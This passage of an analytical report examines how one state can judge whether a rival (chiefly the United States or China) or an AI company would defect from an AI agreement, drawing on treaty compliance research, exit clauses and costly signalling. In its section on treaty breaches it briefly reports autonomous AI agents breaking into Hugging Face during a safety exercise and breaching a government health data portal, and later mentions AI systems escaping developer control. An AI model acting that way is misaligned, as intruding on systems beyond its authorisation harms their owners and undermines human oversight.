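Hitler had set out much larger aims in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, when he had no office to protect and little need to reassure foreign governments. Statements deserve extra weight if the speaker made them before having a reason to deceive, or did not expect outsiders to read them. Both sides in the dispute over China rely on statements not meant for outsiders. Kang and his co-authors cite an internal speech from 2023 in which Xi held up China's growth as a model for developing countries but said that it could not be exported. *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* quotes a secret speech by Xi as evidence of global aims. Such texts are the right place to look, but a handful chosen by people who already hold a view cannot settle the dispute.

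The speeches are decent evidence against the extreme reading that China plans a series of conquests, mainly because China's border settlements are consistent with them. Like Johnston's tests, they are little help in distinguishing a China that is content with its position from one that is waiting until it is stronger. Tsang and Cheung (2024) believe that Xi ranks his hold on power first and China's rise to global pre-eminence second, and that he knows he must engage with the United States until China is ready. A leader with those priorities would also give most of the speeches in the sample.

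Liu asks the critics what evidence would persuade them that China's aims are limited. A should answer a similar question about B before B speaks. If A cannot name any statement that would lower its estimate of the chance that B will defect, it has already decided what B's speeches mean and should stop analysing them.

### From territory to AI

If Kang and his co-authors are right about China's territorial aims, then by Aarne and Petrie's reasoning China would have less to gain from defecting first. But Kang and his co-authors also find that China's leaders care most about the stability of their regime. Those leaders may see an American superintelligence as a threat to that stability, in which case they could race out of fear.

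A state can also want to lead in technology without wanting anyone's land. *China rises in an unstable world* (von Sydow, 2026) examined forecasts by Chinese scholars, who expect China to take the lead in technological innovation and adoption. The Norwegian Intelligence Service (2026) thinks that China and Russia share the goal of reducing America's leading position. China could have that goal without intending to replace the United States, and it might still resist an AI agreement that preserved the American lead.

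Official statements about AI are easy to find but hard to interpret. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*, which described the contest as one for global dominance. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies.

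China's statements were more cooperative at face value, but each government's position in the race would explain what it said almost as well as its preferences would. The United States had the better chips and was restricting their export. A country that is behind gains from rules that spread technology, whatever it would do if it were ahead. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union proposed an international ban on them while its scientists worked on the bomb they tested in 1949. A better test of China's sincerity would be whether it kept asking for shared control after taking the lead.

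Chinese leaders also speak differently at home. In its 2017 AI plan, the government aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. These goals are compatible with the offer of cooperation, because a country can compete hard and still keep an agreement, but given these goals, A should not infer from speeches in Shanghai that China has no interest in being first.

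American officials have been more consistent across audiences. Vice-President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the administration told Americans much the same. An openly competitive government will probably refuse an agreement that would require it to give up a lead. Its stated goals are less useful for predicting whether it would cheat on an agreement it had chosen to sign, and a later government may abandon them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety that Biden had issued in October 2023.

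A specific commitment can still reveal little about whether a state would defect. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was specific enough that an observer could in principle say what would break it. But neither leader had an obvious wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance, so a state that planned to exploit the other's restraint could have agreed just as readily.

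### What companies say they would do

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually detailed promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

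The clause is more informative than a general wish to cooperate because a rival could point to its numbers and ask OpenAI to act. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, and the details would depend on case-by-case agreements. The clause also applies only when the rival is ahead, so if two companies made the same promise and each believed it was ahead, neither would have to stop competing.

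When OpenAI made the promise in 2018, it was a non-profit without a commercial product, so it would have given up far less by stepping aside than a company with large investors and staff who own shares would. The Charter is fair evidence of what OpenAI's founders wanted then, but weaker evidence of what their successors would do when the condition came close to being met, because the founders did not yet have much to gain by breaking the promise.

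A call for everyone to slow down needs similar scrutiny. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company earlier that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. But he had been warning publicly about AI since at least 2014, long before he stood to gain from a pause in this way. That record counts in favour of his sincerity, but the signature adds little because his new company stood to benefit. The same signature from the head of the leading company would have been stronger evidence, because that company had the most to lose from a pause.

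Companies have domestic audiences too, chiefly their employees. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within days. The episode shows that skilled staff can force a company to reverse a decision, though they were not defending a safety promise. If managers recruit people by promising restraint, they could lose researchers by breaking the promise. That risk restrains managers only while the staff believe in the promise, and staff who would grow rich from a faster release may prefer that the company break it.

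A company in a trust dilemma will most naturally promise to slow down if its rivals do. Cooperators and exploiters can both make this promise safely as long as nobody expects the rivals to agree. The offer is more informative if the company names the rivals, the training runs it would stop, the inspectors it would admit and the deadline for accepting. If 60% of cooperators but only 30% of exploiters would make an offer that precise, it has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers a 20% estimate of defection to 11%. The rivals can learn more by accepting, because a company that wanted the agreement would then have little reason to delay, while one that had counted on a refusal would have to find a new objection.

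## Depth of cooperation and institutional ties

A government's treaties seem to be better evidence than its speeches. Others can check which agreements it has joined and whether it kept them. Scholars who studied compliance in the early 1990s found that states generally keep their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish a breach. How much others can rely on that record depends on what the treaties required.

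### What a treaty asks of its members

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras in her own district may have switched to easier pieces.

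States choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect members to keep breaking. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean either that states would keep any treaty or that they sign only those that need little enforcement.

The depth of cooperation is how far a treaty makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the treaty was signed or the trend in the years before as a rough baseline.

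The depth of an AI agreement can depend heavily on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose B's largest training run has grown fourfold every year, and an agreement freezes runs at their present size for two years. The freeze is shallow compared with the situation at signing, because B doesn't have to shrink anything, but deep compared with the trend, because B would end the two years training at a sixteenth of the scale it would otherwise have reached. The trend is the better baseline for a technology that grows this fast. A cap at 20 times the present size would be shallow by either measure, and B would keep to it for two years whatever its intentions.

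Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and Downs and his co-authors use a model of tariffs to show why. Two states each charge 100% without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the promised cut gets larger. To deter cheating, a punishment must cost the cheater at least as much as it gained. If a cheater gains G before the other side responds, then loses L in each of the next n periods, the treaty holds when

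G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where δ is again the value of next period's payoff relative to this period's. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. The sum in brackets is then 0.95 for one period of punishment, 1.85 for two and 19 for punishment that never ends. In their example, a tariff cut of 5% needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

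The same sum limits how much an AI agreement could require. If each month brings a 10% chance that a breakthrough ends the contest (a δ of 0.9), the expected loss from permanent punishment is only 9 times L. With a 20% chance, it falls to 4 times L. When rivals expect the decisive system soon, threats of later punishment can support only a shallow agreement.

Evidence from environmental policy fits this argument. Across one set of multilateral environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and the extent of enforcement was 0.74, so states that wanted large changes in behaviour usually included ways to enforce them.

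Compliance with a deep agreement can tell a forecaster more than compliance with a shallow one. Suppose 98% of cooperators and 95% of exploiters would keep a shallow agreement. B's compliance would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.97 and lower a 20% estimate of defection to 19.5%. Compliance with ten such agreements, even if they were independent, would lower it only to about 15%. If 90% of cooperators but 40% of exploiters would keep a deep agreement, B's compliance with that single agreement would lower the 20% estimate to 10%.

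### Two readings of a breach

Downs and his co-authors were arguing against what they call the managerial school, whose leading members were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The Chayeses held that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that most breaches come from ambiguous texts, governments that lack the capacity to comply, or social and economic changes that governments can't control.

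If so, punishment is usually a mistake. Sanctions look illegitimate because powerful states can impose them on weak ones but seldom face them in return, and retaliation over a minor breach can start a long exchange of reprisals. The Chayeses preferred persuasion, better dispute settlement procedures, and technical and financial help. They also wanted more transparency, because a state expects to gain less from a violation if it expects others to discover it, whether or not sanctions follow.

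Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has played little part in this, but they argue that the treaties in question gave states little reason to cheat. Further progress, such as steeper arms reductions, would create much larger temptations, and they see "precious little evidence" that states would resist those without better enforcement.

The two schools would give A different advice if one of B's companies exceeded a training cap. The managerial reading deserves some weight in AI, because governments do not fully control the systems or the companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the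 United States had signed a treaty against such intrusions, it would have violated the treaty without its government choosing to.

A can learn more from how B responds to a breach, because a government that failed to control a company has reason to accept help monitoring it, while one that ordered the violation would have to find a reason to refuse.

### Screening and constraint

If states join treaties they already intend to keep, joining may have no effect on their later compliance. The best-known attempt to measure this selection effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A member that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. A transitional clause let members postpone acceptance indefinitely, so at any time some members had made the promise and others had not.

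Beth Simmons compared the two groups in 2000 and found that members that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for economic conditions that push governments towards them. Governments also complied more often when others in their region did. She attributed compliance to reputation in competitive markets, where investors may avoid a country that breaks a public legal promise, rather than to pressure from the Fund.

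In 2005 Jana von Stein replied that the treaty might screen states rather than constrain them. The Fund encouraged members to remove their restrictions before accepting the article, so those that accepted already differed from other members, partly in ways that no dataset records, such as how strongly a government believed in open markets. When she used a statistical model that allowed these unrecorded causes of acceptance to affect later conduct too, she found that acceptance had little effect of its own.

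Suppose that 90% of members that accept the article keep payments free, compared with 50% of other members, but that 85% of those that accepted would have kept payments free anyway. The article then raised their compliance by only 5 percentage points, even though the gap between the two groups is 40 points.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that von Stein's model depended on strong assumptions about unobserved factors. They used matching to compare members that had accepted with otherwise similar members that had not, and still found that acceptance made restrictions less likely. But matching corrects only for differences that researchers have recorded, and von Stein's objection was about unobserved ones.

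Whether treaties constrain states or only screen them matters less to a forecaster than to a lawyer who wants to know whether treaties work. If B joined an agreement because it already meant to comply, its joining still predicts compliance. The distinction matters for forecasting when B's preferences change, as they may under a new government. A constraint would bind the new government too, while screening is evidence only about the government that signed.

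In a 2009 study, Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren looked at countries where power had shifted to parties with different preferences from those of the government that accepted the IMF's Article VIII. They found that acceptance still discouraged restrictions on foreign payments. This is the best evidence in the debate that acceptance constrains governments. The finding may not carry over to AI, where a government could gain far more from a breach than from restricting foreign payments, and where no outside investors would punish the breach as quickly.

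### Allies in wartime

Alliances resemble an AI agreement more closely in that a breach can decide who wins a war. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky reported that allies had fought alongside their partners in only 27% of the cases where war tested the alliance. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell pointed out in 2000 that many of these allies had never promised to fight in that war, since an alliance may apply only to an attack by a named enemy, or only in one region. They compared each state's conduct with the exact terms of its treaty and found that members honoured 74.5% of the commitments that wars brought into effect between 1816 and 1944.

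In 2003, Leeds studied the remaining quarter, the alliance commitments that states broke. States were more likely to break a commitment if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also less reliable. She reasoned that governments usually intend to honour the alliances they form, so they tend to break them only after circumstances change, and that some states suffer less than others for doing so.

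In a 2018 reassessment, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the record to 2003. The overall rate at which states fulfilled their commitments fell to about 50%. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards.

Selection also biases these figures, but in the opposite direction to the treaty record. An aggressor prefers to attack a state whose allies it expects to stay out, so wars test unreliable alliances more often than reliable ones. The Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member during the Cold War, so it never tested NATO's promise of mutual defence. The 22% figure therefore probably understates the share of post-war allies that would have fought.

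Neither 50% nor 22% is a good prior for an AI agreement. Leeds's predictors are more useful, and they give reason to worry about a pact between the United States and China. Both are major powers, China is not a democracy, and AI could change the balance between them while the agreement is in force. After an election in one country or a large shift in capability, each should revise its forecast of the other, even if neither has broken a rule.

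### How ties can help a challenger

Johnston counted participation in international institutions as a sign of a status quo power. Stacie Goddard argued in *Embedded Revisionism* (2018) that the same ties can give a dissatisfied state the means to change the international order. She treated institutions as a network and measured a state's position in it in two ways. **Access** is how well connected the state is to the dominant institutions, which give it resources, partners and influence. **Brokerage** is how much the state connects groups that otherwise have few ties to one another, which lets it build support that its opponents can't easily reach.

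She derives four strategies from these measures, each with a historical case.

| | Low brokerage | High brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| High access | Integrated: pursues its aims within the institutions (Russia in the 1820s) | Bridging: uses the institutions to overturn the rules (Prussia in the 1860s) |
| Low access | Rogue: resorts to violence (Japan in the 1930s) | Isolated: leaves and builds a system of its own (the Soviet Union in the early Cold War) |

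Goddard assumes that the state is already dissatisfied and predicts how it will act, so A can't use her scheme to find out whether B is a revisionist, but it could help A decide where to look. In an AI agreement, a dissatisfied B with good access and few followers might lobby inside the inspectorate for a loose reading of "deploy". If B also led a bloc of members that trusted nobody else, it might have the votes to rewrite the clause. If it had little access but many partners, the warning sign would be a rival organisation, perhaps with its own shared data centres. None of these strategies involves hiding a training run, and her theory is little help in predicting that kind of defection.

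The think tank Chatham House describes the United States withdrawing from international organisations and agreements while China strengthens parallel multilateral systems. Washington is meanwhile building Pax Silica, a coalition based on shared interests in secure supply chains rather than democratic values. If China stays in the United Nations and also leads a separate group of developing countries, it moves towards Goddard's bridging position. It could then challenge American preferences on AI without breaking any rule, and A could mistake China's full participation for contentment.

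### Trade as restraint and as leverage

A state that trades heavily with its partners has more to lose if they punish a breach, but a state that controls something the others need can threaten to withhold it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this use of economic ties "weaponized interdependence" in 2019.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that states respond to the trade they expect in future rather than the trade they have now. A dependent state that expects to be cut off may become more aggressive because it has less to gain from peace. Suppose B would gain 6 by breaking an AI agreement, and A would respond by ending trade that is worth 10 to B. B keeps the agreement because it would lose more than it gained. If B comes to believe that A will reduce the value of the trade to 4 whatever B does, then B would lose only 4 by breaking the agreement and would still gain 6, so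 it has reason to break it.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restriction was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in overseas data centres. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month.

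Each government's leverage also restrained the other. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing needed to stop the escalation of export controls, and should hold off on its own rare earth controls because reimposing them would destroy the trade truce.

American leverage over China may not last, because a threat to cut off chips no longer deters a state once it can supply its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. He said China had placed few orders for it because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

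State A should be careful about treating state B's efforts to become self-sufficient as a sign that B will defect. B might plan to break an agreement and want to survive the sanctions, but it might also plan to keep the agreement and fear that A will cut it off anyway. If A has just tightened its export controls, B is about as likely to make these efforts in either case, so they are little evidence of coming defection.

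### What exit clauses reveal

Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it gives notice. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three months. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

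Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He chooses four months because that is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took. (His appendix gives the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.)

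Four months' notice is short by historical standards. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke draws on from a 2010 study of notice periods by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so roughly three quarters of those agreements gave members longer warning. Finke would keep the withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so, he would not recommend a right to withdraw at all.

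A notice period may prevent worse kinds of defection. Finke argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A member that can leave lawfully in four months has less reason to cheat in secret, and the others at least learn that it is leaving. But B can finish its preparations before it gives notice. Finke puts the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months. If A started building when B gave notice and took that long, and B was ready when its notice expired, A would be ready eight months after B.

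The four-month notice clause also protects the leader better than the laggard. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China gave notice and both countries resumed work four months later, the United States would still be ahead. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months' warning that a rival seven months ahead was about to resume. A forecaster should therefore expect the laggard to ask for longer notice even if it has no plan to cheat, and should treat the request as weak evidence of such a plan.

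A state's demands are more informative when they don't fit its position. A laggard that insisted on a very short notice period for withdrawal would give up protection it needs. It might fear an outsider, as Finke does, or it might expect to be the one leaving. A could propose that short notice apply only when an outsider passes a defined level of capability. A state worried about outsiders would lose little by agreeing.

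Many treaties also require a departing member to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member judges this for itself, so the requirement is hardly an obstacle. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A state can also stop participating without using the clause, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, alleging American non-compliance. Other members may therefore get no advance warning even when a treaty has a notice period.

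Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed end date gives every member a reason to prepare for it, and Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final years getting ready to expand. Chip purchases would therefore be weaker evidence of bad faith in the last year of such an agreement than in the first.

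### The United States and China in AI governance

The United States and China have taken part selectively in international discussions of AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, both signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. In September 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint" for the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. In February 2025, China signed the closing statement of the Paris summit, which the United States refused to sign.

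None of these texts was binding, and none required either country to stop anything it was doing. The refusals to sign are slightly more informative than the signatures, because a government that rejects such an undemanding text has made its objection fairly clear. But they are evidence of disagreement about regulation and influence, not of what either government would do after signing a treaty with real obligations.

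American and Chinese technical institutions have had little to do with each other. In November 2024 the United States helped found an international network of AI safety institutes that did not include China. In 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Chinese organisations formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The American centre then published an evaluation, conducted without China's cooperation, that criticised the security and performance of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

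Inspection would be a much deeper form of cooperation, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for AI. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present. It thinks the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. It also thinks China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or training processes.

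Both countries might still accept other forms of verification, since they already admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreement that relied on counting chips, or on the tamper-resistant processors Aarne and Petrie describe, might not require them to expose model weights. If China refused that kind of agreement as well, its refusal would be stronger evidence that it would defect, because the need to keep its models secret would no longer explain it.

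American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but little followed. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said one purpose was to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have them, so both can cooperate on this with little sacrifice. Success would therefore be weak evidence that they could cap their own programmes.

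China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American teams discussed AI on 21 September, during trade consultations. Later that week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a formal dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The texts also use different names for the technology, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it kept its own.

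Whether the exchange took place on time is unclear. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Reports from AsiaOne and the American broadcaster KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), describe what the leaders agreed but mention no separate session of officials. Officials may have met before the end of the month, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

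Bessent announced after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said in one version that humans should be involved in *any* military decision an AI system makes, and in another that no *major* military operation should begin without human involvement. The first could be quite a deep commitment, because it might rule out automatic defences that fire faster than a person can react. The second requires about as little as the Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons did. The agreement came with no announced means of checking compliance.

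On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to KJZZ, nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, so their depth is unknown. The Chinese economist Cui Fan, in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks that the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, the guardrails will mainly test whether China is willing to accept second place, and only secondarily whether the United States will give anything up.

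Public statements about the incident channel do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

The depth of a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents depends on which incidents must be reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The victims would usually notice such an attack anyway, so a warning would reveal little beyond the attack's source. A duty to report any system that escaped its developer's control, even inside a closed laboratory, would require much more disclosure, because each report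 would expose a weakness and something about the system's capability. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials have already recommended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials who read this a reason to report as little as they can.

The table below gives a judgement of how much each tie requires of the two countries, compared with what they would probably have done without it.

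| Tie | United States | China | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Very shallow |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Very shallow |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Very shallow |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Founding member | Not a member | Shallow |
| Human involvement in major military operations, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Shallow, and unverified |
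| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Shallow unless the threshold for alerts is low |
| Foreign inspection of advanced AI development | Not accepted | Not accepted | Would be deep |

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

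Shallow ties can serve that purpose, and they give A a contact to call if an AI system causes a crisis, but they are weak grounds for a forecast. Neither government has yet had to choose between keeping an AI agreement and protecting something it valued, so even a perfect record on every item in the table should barely change A's estimate. The first useful evidence may come if the United States or China alerts the other to an incident that the other had not discovered.

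## Costly signals and the limits of reading intentions

A warning about a hidden incident would be informative because sending it would harm the sender. A government that planned to exploit the agreement might not think a reputation for honesty was worth that harm. But it would still send the warning if it expected to gain enough from being trusted.

### The separating condition

Let c be what a signal costs B. Let v be what B gains if A trusts it, written v_R for a restrained B and v_A for an aggressive one. A restrained B sends the signal if v_R is at least c, and an aggressive B stays silent if v_A is below c. The signal therefore separates the two types when

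v_A < c ≤ v_R.

Suppose A would lift its export controls if it trusted B. Lifting them might be worth 15 to a restrained B, which expects decades of trade, and 8 to an aggressive B, which expects A to catch it cheating within a few years. A signal that costs 10 would then tell the two types apart, because only a restrained B would send it. Both types would send a signal that costs 5, and neither would send one that costs 20.

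Now suppose B expects a breakthrough that would let it dominate A. An aggressive B might gain 100 if A leaves it alone until then, so it would willingly give up 10 to earn A's trust. Requiring a larger sacrifice doesn't help, because the restrained B stops being willing at 15. Whenever the aggressive type values trust more than the restrained type does, it will make any sacrifice the restrained type would, so A can't use the sacrifice to tell that B is restrained.

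Even a small chance of the breakthrough can make the signal fail. If B has a probability q of achieving it, trust is worth 8(1 − q) + 100q, or 8 + 92q, to an aggressive B. Having to give up 10 to send the signal deters an aggressive B only if q is below about 2%. Even 15, the most a restrained B would give up, works only if q is below about 8%.

A signal can still work if it hurts the aggressive type more than the restrained one. Suppose B lets a foreign inspectorate cut the power to its main data centre if B attacks anyone. A restrained B loses some secrecy, worth perhaps 5, while an aggressive B loses the use of the data centre when it most wants it.

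### Four ways to pay

In 1997 James Fearon, who had earlier described how audiences punish leaders for backing down, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it can't recover, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it commits itself in a way that will hurt it later only if it breaks its word.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes these two mechanisms by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost. The other two combinations are installment costs, which the sender bears in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears at once but can offset by keeping its word.

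Many real signals combine more than one kind of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a reducible cost because it would have made a war less painful for the United States. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This report was among the last that Nikita Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

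Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The table gives one of their examples for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test models |
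| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing to account for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

Some of these signals would reveal little about B's type. A would-be defector also wants to know what its systems can do, so it might build the testing facilities anyway, and engineers who can interpret a model can probably make better use of it. Chip accounting is more useful to A, more because it makes cheating easier to see than because it is a costly signal.

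Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat had a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 under one of the mechanisms. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were as follows.

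| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat more credible than one that carried no cost. High installment costs produced a gain so small that it could have been due to chance, and Quek suggests that people discount future costs. Low costs helped only when they were reducible, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can suggest a lack of resolve.

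However, the special result for reducible costs may be largely due to the wording. A country that pays 10 and gets it back for keeping its word ends up in the same position as one that loses 10 only for breaking it. Participants rated these two arrangements almost equally credible at a cost of 2 (4.04 and 4.18) and at a cost of 10 (4.95 and 4.91). The ratings differed widely only when the threats cost nothing (3.11 and 4.45), although those threats should have been equally credible. Reducible costs therefore seem more effective mainly because their rating at zero cost was so low. The experiment also tested only threats, and promises of restraint are harder to make credible.

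### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

A state making a threat wants to look determined to fight for its goals, while a state offering reassurance wants its goals to look compatible with the other side's. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is systematically harder.

A rising state that is willing to fight now will probably be more willing once it is stronger. But one that cooperates now may be doing so only because it is weak, which is one reason Johnston's tests could not settle China's intentions in 2003.

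Honest states also tend to give up more when they reassure a rival than when they threaten one. A state that means to fight loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, and the weapons it buys to show resolve will be useful in the war. But a state that disarms to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to all of them. If B halts a training run to reassure A, it also falls behind a third power, C. Even a well-meaning B may therefore offer only a concession small enough that an aggressive B could make it too.

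Another weakness of public promises of restraint is that voters often dislike concessions to a rival and may forgive a leader who goes back on one. Yoder cites experiments in which publics punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that was more encouraging about assurances. Takei studied a country's reputation abroad, so the findings may be compatible. Foreign governments may care about a broken promise that voters would overlook.

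A also has to work out which goal explains B's action. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping, and Washington would worry much more about the last two. A government with hostile aims has reason to give the explanation its rival minds least, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. If B keeps inspectors out of a laboratory, it will say it is protecting commercial secrets whether or not it is hiding a forbidden training run. In bargaining, by contrast, states gain from revealing which issue matters most to them, because they want concessions on that issue.

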